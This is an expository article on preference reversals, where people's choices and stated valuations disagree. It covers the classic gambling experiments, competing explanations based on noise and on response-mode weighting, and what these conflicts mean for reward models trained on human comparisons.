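# Learning what people prefer when their choices and stated valuations disagree

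## Choices, stated values and the problem for a learner

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one option over another and then states a higher value for the option they turned down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported the pattern in 1971, in experiments with simple bets. It troubled economists because most economic theory assumes that choices and stated prices reflect the same underlying preference. It also matters for software that learns people's preferences from their choices and ratings, because the software has to handle cases where the two disagree.

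Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, illustrated the pattern with two bets:

- The P-bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its expected value, the average payoff over many plays, is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- The $-bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

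Take a person who sees both bets and picks the P-bet. Later the same person sees each bet alone and names a price for it: $3 for the P-bet and $5 for the $-bet. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, uses these prices, with a nearly identical pair of bets, to spell out the contradiction:

1. A price of $5 for the $-bet means that the person would be equally happy with $5 or with the $-bet.
2. The person prefers $5 to $3, because more money is better.
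3. A price of $3 for the P-bet means that the person would be equally happy with $3 or with the P-bet.
4. If preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), the person prefers the $-bet to the P-bet.
5. But the person chose the P-bet.

Few people would give up the idea that more money is better, so when choices and stated valuations disagree, the two main possible explanations are that transitivity fails or that procedure invariance does. Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. Economists had mostly taken it for granted, and Braga makes it the defining feature of any theory of rational choice.

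The inconsistency can also cost the person money. An experimenter who owns both bets could sell this person the $-bet for $5, take it back in exchange for the P-bet (which the person says they would rather play), and then buy back the P-bet for $3. The experimenter would own both bets again, have gained $2, and could repeat the trades.

### The founding experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic had reason to expect the conflict because they had found in 1968 that people's choices among bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they gave depended mostly on the amounts to win or lose. People should then tend to choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second. In each of three experiments, participants chose one bet from each of a series of such pairs, then priced every bet separately.

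The first experiment had 173 male undergraduates, who knew that they would not play the bets. They made their choices, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In a standard reversal, someone chooses the P-bet but later asks more for the $-bet. Of the 173, 127 did this every time they chose the P-bet. The non-standard reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 participants never made one. The table gives the share of all paired answers that fell into each group.

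| Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment | Price requested | Stakes | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (173 people) | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| II (66 people) | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| III (14 people) | Lowest selling price | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

Standard reversals were less common in the second experiment, which used buying prices instead of selling prices. Sellers in the first experiment priced the $-bets $3.56 above expected value on average, and the P-bets 7 cents below it. Buyers in the second priced both kinds of bet below expected value. This suggests that high selling prices for $-bets were a large part of the conflict, but it does not show that those prices were wrong, since a bet can be worth more to someone than its expected value.

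The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to see which features of a bet affected choices and which affected prices. The difference between the two bets' possible losses correlated at 0.82 with the number of people who chose the P-bet, but had no differential effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number who priced the $-bet higher, and at −0.03 with choices. People seem to have focused on losses when choosing and on prizes when pricing.

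The participants do not appear to have been simply indifferent between the bets. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average rating was 3.10 when they chose the P-bet but later priced the $-bet higher, and 3.06 when they chose the P-bet and also priced it higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether careless slips could produce the pattern. Suppose that people truly prefer the P-bet with probability p, that they misreport their preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing, and that a slip is equally likely whichever bet they prefer. Let a and d be the shares of consistent answers favouring the P-bet and the $-bet, b the share of standard reversals and c the share of non-standard ones. The slip rates then cancel out:

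p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability p, but the right side was between about 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. The left side comes closest at p = 0.5, but the two kinds of reversal would then be equally common, and they plainly were not. So even-handed slips cannot explain the reversals. The test does not rule out other forms of noise, such as noise that affects the price of one bet more than the other, or that varies from person to person.

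The 14 participants in the third experiment worked one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel and took home between 80 cents and $8. They went through the choices and the prices three times each, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Eleven still made standard reversals, so the experimenter interviewed them and pressed them to fix the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how the cycle of trades would drain their points. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

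Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They suspected that the earlier participants had too little reason to think hard, because most had played for imaginary money and the rest for points without knowing the exchange rate until the end. They also worried that people who play many bets grow richer as they play, which might change their attitude to risk. So they reused the 1971 bets with two groups. One group received a flat $7. The other played for real money, and the experimenters paid out on only one task, drawn at random at the end.

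The effect persisted. Braga recounts that when people set prices, they contradicted 56% of their P-bet choices in the flat-fee group and 70% in the real-money group. In a second experiment, Grether and Plott dropped the word "sell", in case it had triggered a habit of asking for more than one would accept, and asked for the exact sum that would leave the person indifferent. Reversals were about as frequent as before. They concluded that the data, taken at face value, suggest that people may not be optimising anything, even in the simplest choices.

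Other researchers looked for conditions that would remove preference reversals. In 1982 Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the nominal stakes by 100, using play money that participants later converted into a share of a real prize pool. Participants' valuations contradicted 45% of their P-bet choices, against 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's data. In the same year Reilly told participants the expected value of each bet, which lowered the reversal rate significantly but left it high. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. Real stakes and gambling experience may reduce the effect, but neither has removed it.

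### Ways of asking

A response mode is the form in which a person gives an answer. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) divide the questions into two types. A choice task asks a person to pick one of two options. A valuation task asks the person to state an option's worth as a number, usually an indifference value, which is the amount they would be just as happy to have as the option.

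That number can take several forms. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person says is worth as much as a gamble, such as a 60% chance of $30. A probability equivalent is the chance of winning a fixed prize, such as $20, that the person says is worth as much as the same gamble. Someone who cared only about expected value would give a certainty equivalent of $18 and a probability equivalent of 90%. Both answers carry the same information about the gamble, one in dollars and the other as a probability, and procedure invariance requires that this difference not affect the person's measured preferences.

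A selling price should equal the certainty equivalent, but sellers have a motive to exaggerate. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1974; first published in 1964) described the usual remedy. The participant owns a bet and states the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer equals or exceeds the stated price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the participant plays the bet.

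Suppose the bet is worth $3 to the participant. If they state $4 and the offer is $3.50, they miss a sale they would have liked. If they state $2 and the offer is $2.50, they sell the bet for less than it is worth to them. The stated price determines only whether they sell, and the randomly drawn offer determines how much they receive, so they can do no better than to state $3.

Braga points out that this argument relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that a preference between two gambles does not depend on what they have in common. Someone who violates that axiom could state a price other than their certainty equivalent, and so appear to reverse their preference, even if their preferences are transitive. Participants may also misunderstand the mechanism. In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues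 (2019) broadly replicated an earlier result of Cason and Plott, whose participants made errors consistent with many of them mistaking the mechanism for an auction that pays the price they name. A seller who believed that would have reason to overstate. This confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments of 1971 produced reversals without the mechanism.

A price list produces a valuation without asking for a number. The participant sees a table in which each row offers a choice between the gamble and a sure sum, and the sum rises from row to row. The row where the participant switches from the gamble to the money gives the valuation. Valuations from price lists often conflict with single choices, even though every row is itself a choice. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe experiments in which one group faced a single choice and another group met the same choice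 as one row of a list. In most of several hundred experiments, people picked the safer option more often when the choice stood alone, which is the same direction of disagreement as in the standard reversal.

### What a learner does with the answers

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a numerical reward to each outcome. In chess the function is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is unclear how to write one for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work.

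Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward function under which people's observed behaviour would be close to optimal. Rawat and Rust describe a large application in Google Maps, where a model inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices in much the same way for decades. In both fields, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. Rewards are therefore often not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine them.

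Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to fit language models to human preferences, starts from explicit comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such picks, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons are appealing partly because people find it much easier to say which response they prefer than to give each one a calibrated score.

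The link between picks and scores is usually the logit choice model, which machine-learning researchers call the Bradley–Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are the values of two options, then

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Equal values give a probability of 50%. An advantage of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only differences between values, so adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the probabilities, and choices identify values only up to that constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple interpretation in which each option has a fixed value, a random disturbance with a particular distribution shifts that value on each occasion, and the person picks the option whose shifted value is higher. The standard model therefore already treats inconsistency as noise around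 one fixed set of values.

No utility function can represent a preference reversal. If we treat sums of money as options with their own values, the answers from the opening example require u(P-bet) > u($-bet) = u($5) > u($3) = u(P-bet), which would make u(P-bet) greater than itself. Fang and colleagues use rock–paper–scissors to make the general point that no scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle.

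When this happens, training still produces a reward function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual training objective selects the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, weighting each pair of options by how often it appears in the data. The reward function therefore depends on the mix of questions.

The 1971 data show how much this could matter. In the first experiment, people chose the P-bet 51% of the time, which the logit formula converts to a lead of 0.04 for the P-bet, practically a tie. The same people priced the $-bet higher 88.4% of the time. A learner that treated each pair of prices as a comparison would put the $-bet ahead by about 2.0. If it learned from equal numbers of choices and price comparisons, it would put the $-bet ahead by about 0.8, which matches neither the choices nor the prices. These figures pool many people and several pairs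 of bets, so they don't describe any individual. A reward model that pools its raters has the same limitation.

### Three readings of a conflict

What the learner should do depends on why the answers disagree. If the cause is noise, meaning random variation that averages out over repetitions, the person has one preference, and choices and prices are both imperfect evidence of it. The learner should then use both and give less weight to whichever varies more. O'Donoghue and colleagues see no reason to expect choosing and pricing to be equally noisy, and they show that even with stable preferences, a group's choices and prices may favour the safer option at different rates.

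An offset is a systematic shift that a response mode adds to answers, and repetition does not remove it. If asking for a selling price raises the stated value of the $-bet by $3 and barely changes that of the P-bet, collecting a thousand more prices will make the estimate for the $-bet more precise but leave it about $3 too high. The learner has to estimate the shift and subtract it, or discard the affected answers, and either approach requires identifying which answers are affected. A reversal alone does not identify them, because prices that are too high for the $-bet and choices that favor the P-bet too much can produce the same pair of answers. Some researchers who work with price lists treat single choices as the gold standard, but that is an assumption about which answers to trust.

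Much of the preference-reversal literature goes further and concludes that people often have no settled preference between such options, and construct one in response to the question. Some of the 1971 participants talked this way. One said he used "two different models" to reach his prices and his choices, and saw no need to change either. If this is right, there is no true value for the learner to recover. It could keep a separate estimate for each response mode, report the conflict, or ask the person to resolve it. If it must act on a single reward function, someone has to decide which answers count, and collecting more data of the same kind will not remove the need for that decision.

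Asking the same questions repeatedly can partly test whether the conflict is noise. If it is, a person's most frequent choice and average prices should come to agree. If the cause is an offset, or if the person has no settled preference, the disagreement should persist, so repetition cannot distinguish between those two explanations. In the third experiment of 1971, standard reversals still made up 32% of the final answers after two earlier rounds and a reminder. This is some evidence against pure noise, but three rounds are not many. Repeating a question may also change how people answer it, as well as averaging out their slips. Braga reports that in an experiment Harold Lindman published in 1971, participants' prices had moved closer to their choices by the sixth round.

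## The view that people have one preference, measured with unequal noise

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that random errors can produce more reversals in one direction than the other when one task is noisier, even if neither task is biased. Standard reversals far outnumber non-standard ones, but this imbalance does not by itself rule out the noise view.

### One true value and two amounts of noise

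Their basic case compares a gamble with a sure sum, s. The person has one indifference value for the gamble, v, and uses it in both tasks. In a valuation task, the person states v plus some valuation noise. In a choice task, the person acts as if the gamble were worth v plus some choice noise, and takes the sure sum if it is at least that large. Both kinds of noise average zero. If F_c(x) is the probability that choice noise is no greater than x, and F_v(x) is the same for valuation noise, then

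probability of choosing the sure sum = F_c(s − v)

probability of stating a value below the sure sum = F_v(s − v)

The same v appears in both lines, so the underlying preference does not depend on the question. Only the noise does.

Suppose a gamble is worth $12 to someone, and both kinds of noise are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $6 for choices and $2 for valuations. If offered a sure $10 instead of the gamble, they take it only when choice noise is −$2 or lower, which is a third of a standard deviation below zero and happens 37% of the time. Their stated value falls below $10 only when valuation noise is below −$2, which is a full standard deviation below zero and happens 16% of the time. An observer would conclude that the person is more cautious when choosing. With a sure $14, the figures are 63% and 84%, and the same observer would conclude that the person is less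 cautious when choosing. The conclusion reverses because more noise moves the percentages closer to 50%, whichever option the person prefers.

If the two kinds of noise are independent, a single choice and a single valuation contradict each other 41% of the time, whether the offer is $10 or $14. When the offer is $10, the person takes the money but values the gamble above $10 in 31% of cases, and chooses the gamble but values it below $10 in 10%. Someone with a stable preference and unbiased answers therefore shows the standard reversal about three times as often as the opposite one. When the offer is $14, the opposite reversal is more common.

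Lichtenstein and Slovic's test for careless slips does not count against this model, because they assumed one slip rate for all choices and another for all prices. In this model, slips become more likely as the two options get closer in value, and they may be more common for some people than others.

### What symmetric noise rules out

The assumption that noise averages zero is very weak. Suppose the same person, whose true value is $12, is offered $13. If choice noise is +$2 one time in five and −$0.50 otherwise, the person takes the $13 in 80% of choices. If valuation noise is +$2 four times in five and −$8 otherwise, the person states $14 in 80% of valuations and $4 in the rest. These valuations average $12, but only 20% of them imply that the person prefers the $13. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how to construct such noise for any pair of percentages between 0 and 100, so a model that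 assumes only mean-zero noise can fit any such result.

They therefore add the assumption that noise is symmetric: an error of +$3 is as likely as an error of −$3. This makes F_c(0) and F_v(0) both equal to one half, and their main result for individuals follows directly:

- If s > v, then F_c(s − v) ≥ ½ and F_v(s − v) ≥ ½.
- If s < v, then F_c(s − v) ≤ ½ and F_v(s − v) ≤ ½.

Both probabilities must lie on the same side of one half. If someone usually picks the gamble over $10, their stated values must usually be above $10 too. This holds whenever both kinds of noise have a median of zero, even if the noise isn't symmetric.

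The rule limits only which option a person's answers favor more often. Suppose the sure sum is $1 above the true value, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of $8 in choices and $0.60 in valuations. Then 55% of choices and 95% of valuations favor the sure sum. Assuming normal noise narrows the possibilities very little, because it can produce almost any pair of percentages on the same side of 50%.

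### From one person to a group

Few experiments ask one person the same question often enough to measure these probabilities. Researchers usually compare the share of a group that chooses the sure sum with the share whose valuations favour it. People in the group have different true values, and the amount of noise in their answers may also differ.

The same-side rule can fail for a group of such people even when each of them obeys it. Suppose half of a group values a gamble at $9, with a standard deviation of $0.60 in their choices and $8 in their stated values. When the alternative is a sure $10, 95% of their choices and 55% of their valuations favour the $10. The other half values the gamble at $11 and has the two standard deviations swapped, so 45% of their choices and 5% of their valuations favour the $10. Across the whole group, 70% of choices but only 30% of valuations favour the $10.

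This example works only if what people prefer is linked to which task they find noisy. If the noise in each task is the same for everyone, a 70–30 split is impossible, but smaller splits can still occur. Suppose the standard deviations are again 6 for choices and 2 for valuations, the sure amount is $14, and 30% of people value the gamble at $2 while 70% value it at $16. Then 55% of choices but only 41% of valuations favour the $14. The same-side rule is safe for the group only if everyone has the same noise and true values are spread symmetrically around their mean.

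O'Donoghue and colleagues use the term "attainable set" for the pairs of shares that a set of assumptions allows. The table describes this set for each version of the model and gives its size as a fraction of all conceivable pairs. In the third row, a is the choice share minus 50 points and b is the valuation share minus 50 points.

| Assumptions, besides one true value per person | Pairs of shares the model allows | Fraction of all pairs |
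|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in choices and valuations | The two shares are equal | A single line |
| Symmetric noise | The shares differ by at most 50 points | 3/4 |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | Either b − 2a or 2b − a lies between −50 and 50 | 2/3 |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | Both shares are at least 50%, or both are at most 50% | 1/2 |

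The results also apply to the classic experiment with two bets, where the share of people choosing the P-bet minus the share pricing it higher equals the rate of standard reversals minus the rate of non-standard ones. In the first experiment of 1971, 51% chose the P-bet and 12% priced it higher. That gap of about 39 points is within the limit for symmetric noise, even if the noise is unrelated to preferences.

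If valuations favoured the P-bet only 12% of the time, then a model with symmetric noise can fit those numbers only if people truly preferred the $-bet in at least three-quarters of the comparisons and chose against that preference more than a third of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the participants' own ratings, since those who reversed rated the strength of their preference at about 3 out of 4.

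### Why equal shares are the exception

Most earlier studies tested for stable preferences by asking whether the two shares were equal. Identical noise would justify that test. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if one task is noisier than the other, and true values form a symmetric, single-peaked distribution that is unrelated to the noise, then the shares are equal only when the sure sum happens to match the population's mean true value. At that point both shares are 50%. (The result sets aside cases where everyone gives the same answer.)

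To see why, suppose that people's true values average $12 with a standard deviation of $3, and that the noise is the same as before. Differences between people add to the variation in both tasks, so the total standard deviation is √(9 + 36) = 6.7 for choices and √(9 + 4) = 3.6 for valuations. A sure $10 is 0.30 standard deviations below the mean for choices and 0.55 below it for valuations, so people favour it in 38% of choices and 29% of valuations. For a sure $14, the figures are 62% and 71%. The gaps between the two tasks are narrower than for a single person, but they disappear only when the sure amount is $12.

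Experimenters rarely know the mean true value when they design a study, so the sure sums they pick would match it only by luck. The apparent direction of the conflict also depends on those sums. If choices are the noisier task, experiments with sure sums mostly below the mean would repeatedly find people more cautious in choices than in valuations, and the result would look like a robust fact about choosing.

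### Regression to the mean

Noise also undermines a check on whether stated prices reflect people's preferences. In this check, people who value the gamble at exactly $18 choose between the gamble and $18. If their preferences are stable, one might expect half to choose each option.

With the population just described, they would not. Some people who state $18 do value the gamble at $18, but true values that high are rare. More often, the person's true value is closer to $12 and their valuation noise happened to be positive. For normal distributions, the best estimate is

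expected true value = mean + [preference variance / (preference variance + noise variance)] × (stated value − mean)

which here gives 12 + (9/13) × 6 = $16.15. Someone who states $6 has an expected true value of $7.85 by the same formula. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: extreme measurements tend to come from less extreme true values.

A sure $18 is therefore a good deal for most people who stated $18. With choice noise of 6, about 62% of them would take it and so appear to have overpriced the gamble. People who stated $6 would take a sure $6 only 38% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a more general version that does not require normal distributions. They show that people offered the sum they stated split evenly between the sure sum and the gamble only if that sum equals the population mean.

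Unlike an offset, noise leaves the average of everyone's stated values correct, and the formula lowers high valuations while raising low ones. Averaging repeated valuations reduces the noise. If someone's valuations average $18 over four independent attempts, the noise variance falls from 4 to 1 and the expected true value rises to $17.40. So regression to the mean can explain why the people who name the highest prices seem to overvalue a bet, but it cannot explain why a whole group prices that bet too high on average.

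### Imprecise preferences and the opposite reversal

O'Donoghue and colleagues treat each person's true value as a single number. *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* (Butler and Loomes, 2007) starts from the idea that many people are unsure what an option is worth to them. It builds on an unpublished 1986 model by MacCrimmon and Smith, which Butler and Loomes later described in more detail in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*. People can rule out values that are obviously too high or too low, but they cannot confidently say which option they prefer at values in the range between, called the imprecision interval. When asked for a single number, they may pick any point in the interval.

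The bets in the 2007 experiment show how this could produce reversals. The P-bet gave a 70% chance of 24 Australian dollars (A$24), and the $-bet gave a 25% chance of A$80. A sensible person wouldn't value the P-bet above A$24 but could value the $-bet at anything up to A$80. Someone unsure what the bets are worth to them could therefore name a much higher price for the $-bet than for the P-bet.

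Butler and Loomes also asked for probability equivalents. For each bet, people stated what chance of winning A$160, a prize larger than either bet offered, would be equally good. A 25% chance of A$160 is better than a 25% chance of A$80, so a sensible answer for the $-bet cannot exceed 25%. For the P-bet, it can be as high as 70%. Because the P-bet now has the higher limit, the model predicts that reversals will run the other way.

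*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) reports the rates that Butler and Loomes found in 2007. With money values, 50.2% of the answers were standard reversals and 0.75% were non-standard. With probability equivalents, 5.2% were standard and 18.0% were non-standard, meaning that people chose the $-bet but gave the P-bet a higher probability equivalent. Butler and Loomes believed that nobody had reported this pattern before.

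Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, also measured the range over which each participant felt less than completely sure. These intervals were wider for the $-bet when people answered in money, and wider for the P-bet when they answered in probabilities. No payment scheme could reward honest reports of the intervals, which leaves some doubt about them, but the participants' choices for real money showed the same pattern. As the sure sum rose, the share of people who stuck with the $-bet fell more gradually than the share who stuck with the P-bet, which indicates that choices involving the $-bet were noisier. As the chance of winning A$160 rose, the share sticking with the $-bet fell more steeply, which indicates that choices involving the P-bet were noisier.

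The opposite reversal shows that people do not have a general tendency to be more cautious when choosing than when valuing. The cause of the disagreement must depend on whether people answer with a probability or a sum of money. Imprecision does depend on this, but attention might too. A question about probabilities might lead people to pay more attention to probabilities, which would also favour the P-bet.

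Butler and Loomes's account is also looser than the model of O'Donoghue and colleagues. It does not specify how likely a person is to pick each point in the interval, and it does not require the picks to centre on a true value. If the interval contains no true value, a learner could recover the interval but nothing more precise.

### Blavatskyy's model of probabilistic choice

The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy proposed a more exact model in 2009, partly in response to these results. Each person has stable preferences that follow expected utility theory but chooses between options with some randomness. In a shorter notation than Collins and James use, the model is

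probability of choosing A over B = φ(d_A) / (φ(d_A) + φ(d_B))

Here d_A is the expected utility of A minus the expected utility of what the two options have in common, d_B is the same for B, and φ is a function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. The common part is the best gamble that A and B each stochastically dominate or equal. (One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible sum, and a better chance for some.) The formula therefore compares how much each option improves on the common part. If A dominates B, then B offers no improvement and the person always chooses A.

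The simplest version sets φ(x) = x and measures utility in dollars. The P-bet and the $-bet from 2007 share a 25% chance of A$24, which is worth A$6 on average. The P-bet's expected value is A$16.80, or A$10.80 more than the shared part. The $-bet's expected value is A$20, or A$14 more than the shared part. The person truly prefers the $-bet but chooses the P-bet 10.8/24.8, or about 44%, of the time.

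The model uses the same formula for stated values. It treats people valuing a bet as if they were comparing it with every possible sure sum. The probability that they state less than A$15, for example, equals the probability that they would choose A$15 over the bet. The stated value is a random draw from a distribution that runs from zero to A$24 for the P-bet and from zero to A$80 for the $-bet. When one value is drawn independently for each bet, the $-bet's value is higher about 60% of the time.

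Multiplying the probability of a choice by the probability of a valuation that contradicts it gives the rate of that kind of reversal. The calculation for probability equivalents is the same, except that it uses chances of winning A$160 instead of sure sums.

| 2007 bets | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Money values, simplest version of the formula | 26% | 22% |
| Money values, observed | 50.2% | 0.75% |
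| Probability equivalents, simplest version of the formula | 22% | 28% |
| Probability equivalents, observed | 5.2% | 18.0% |

The formula predicts both directions correctly from a single stable preference, without assuming that people think differently about money and probabilities. However, the sizes it predicts are badly wrong. Curved utility or a steeper φ would change the numbers, but a more flexible version that Collins and James fitted to their own data still predicted too few standard reversals for money values.

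In the model, averaging many valuations also may not remove the error caused by noise. In the simplest version, the median stated value of each bet equals its expected value, which is A$20 for the $-bet. But valuations of the $-bet can go as high as A$80, which pulls their average up to A$25.92. Valuations of the P-bet can go no higher than A$24, and their average is A$15.31. A learner that averaged thousands of these valuations would value the $-bet about A$6 too high and the P-bet about A$1.50 too low, while one that used medians would get both right. In 1971, sellers' average prices were likewise well above expected value for $-bets and slightly below it for P-bets.

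### Can noise fit anything?

Critics of these models can object that a researcher who is free to choose the noise can explain almost any result. The attainable sets support this objection, because even the strictest version with unequal noise allows half of all conceivable pairs of shares. A result inside that set is therefore only weak evidence that preferences are stable. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* makes a related point about models in which a person's preferences vary at random from one question to the next. Such a model can reproduce the lopsided pattern, but only with distributions of preferences that are hard to justify.

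Estimated noise can also hide a mistake in the rest of the model. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, analysed portfolio choices from four earlier studies and found that the noise term absorbs systematic behaviour that the assumed type of preference cannot account for. The same could happen in a reward model. If asking for a price adds $3 to every answer and the model has no term for this offset, it will estimate a value between those implied by the choices and the prices, and treat the remaining disagreement as noise.

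The best reply is that researchers don't have to leave the noise free. They can ask one person the same question many times. If that person takes $10 over the gamble in 70% of choices but values the gamble above $10 in 70% of valuations, no amount of symmetric noise can reconcile the two, provided there are enough answers to rule out chance. Repetition also reveals how noisy each task is, which turns a broad region into a precise prediction. With normal noise, the choice share must equal

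Φ((σ_v / σ_c) × Φ⁻¹(valuation share))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_v and σ_c are the standard deviations of valuation and choice noise. With standard deviations of 2 and 6, a sure sum that 98% of the person's valuations favour should win about 75% of their choices. A result of 95%, or of 55%, would count against the model.

Data that link each person's choices to their valuations allow sharper tests even without many repetitions. The regression-to-the-mean result predicts how people should choose when the sure sum equals the value they stated. If preferences and noise are normally distributed, researchers can also estimate the mean true value separately from choices and from valuations and compare the two. O'Donoghue and colleagues rarely rejected stable preferences when they used the broad regions, but often did when they compared the means. In *Do Preference Reversals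 Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) used a very general model of random preferences and still found signs that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes.

A rejection is not conclusive either, because every test assumes something about the noise as well as assuming one preference. Prices that are skewed upwards, as in Blavatskyy's model, could make the two means differ even for a person with a single stable preference. Researchers can check for this skew separately by looking at the spread of one person's repeated valuations of the same bet.

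## The view that asking for a price gives money extra weight

In the noise models, the form of the question changes how much answers vary, but not what the person values. Psychologists who studied preference reversals proposed that it also changes how much weight people give each attribute of an option. A simple bet has two main attributes, the chance of winning and the prize. On this view, people give the prize more weight when they price a bet than when they choose between bets.

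### How a change of weights reverses an order

Suppose a person scores each bet from 0 to 10 on its chance of winning and on its prize, and then takes a weighted sum:

value = w × probability score + (1 − w) × prize score

| | Probability score | Prize score | Value when choosing (w = 0.6) | Value when pricing (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| $-bet | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

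This person chooses the P-bet but puts a higher price on the $-bet, even without noise. The order flips when w crosses 0.5. The person's answers are perfectly transitive within each task, so the reversal violates procedure invariance, not transitivity.

One proposed reason for the change is scale compatibility, meaning that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic gives two reasons to expect this. First, converting one kind of quantity into another takes effort and introduces errors, so people may rely less on attributes they have to convert. Second, a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet.

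Slovic and Lichtenstein had already suggested a mechanism in 1968. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards to allow for the chance of not winning it. Suppose each of the 1971 bets is worth its expected value to someone, but they make only 90% of the necessary adjustment when pricing it. The P-bet's $4 prize is only 5 cents above the bet's expected value, so they price it half a cent too high. The $-bet's $16 prize is $12.06 above the bet's expected value, so they price it $1.21 too high.

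The other proposed reason is the prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) put forward in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They hypothesized that people give the more important attribute more weight when choosing between two options than when matching them, which means filling in a missing number to make the options equally attractive.

Slovic illustrates this view with two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked that programme. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and gave the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. For example, someone who said that the more expensive programme would have to cost less than its actual $55 million evidently preferred the cheaper one. Only 4% of the preferences inferred in this way favoured the programme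 that saved more lives.

The proposed explanation is that choosing requires only a reason to prefer one option, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Matching requires people to decide how much money a life is worth. Pricing a bet is a kind of matching, so if people consider the chance of winning the more important attribute, the prominence effect also predicts the standard reversal.

The weights in the table can result from scale compatibility, which adds weight to money when people set a price, or from prominence, which adds weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

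### Evidence that separates the two effects

If scale compatibility causes reversals, they should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this in *Compatibility effects in judgment and choice*. Slovic reports that participants saw three pairs of bets with money prizes and three with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town. The reversal rate was 41% for the money bets and 24% for the others. This supports scale compatibility, but more than half of the effect remained without money prizes, so something else must contribute too.

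Slovic and colleagues also found compatibility effects when people predicted market values and course grades. An attribute influenced the prediction more when it matched the scale of the answer. These predictions don't involve preferences, so the effect seems to be a general feature of how people produce numbers.

The prominence effect also appears in choices without risk. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over an upgraded computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. In all, 41% of participants reversed their preference. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options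 or gave money values. Ratings fell in between. For options without risk, prominence was much the stronger of the two effects.

### The 1990 diagnosis

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) added a fixed sum of money to the usual experiment to locate the source of the conflict. Participants priced the $-bet and the P-bet, and also chose between the two bets and between each bet and the fixed sum. The diagnosis uses only standard reversals in which the fixed sum lies between the two stated prices.

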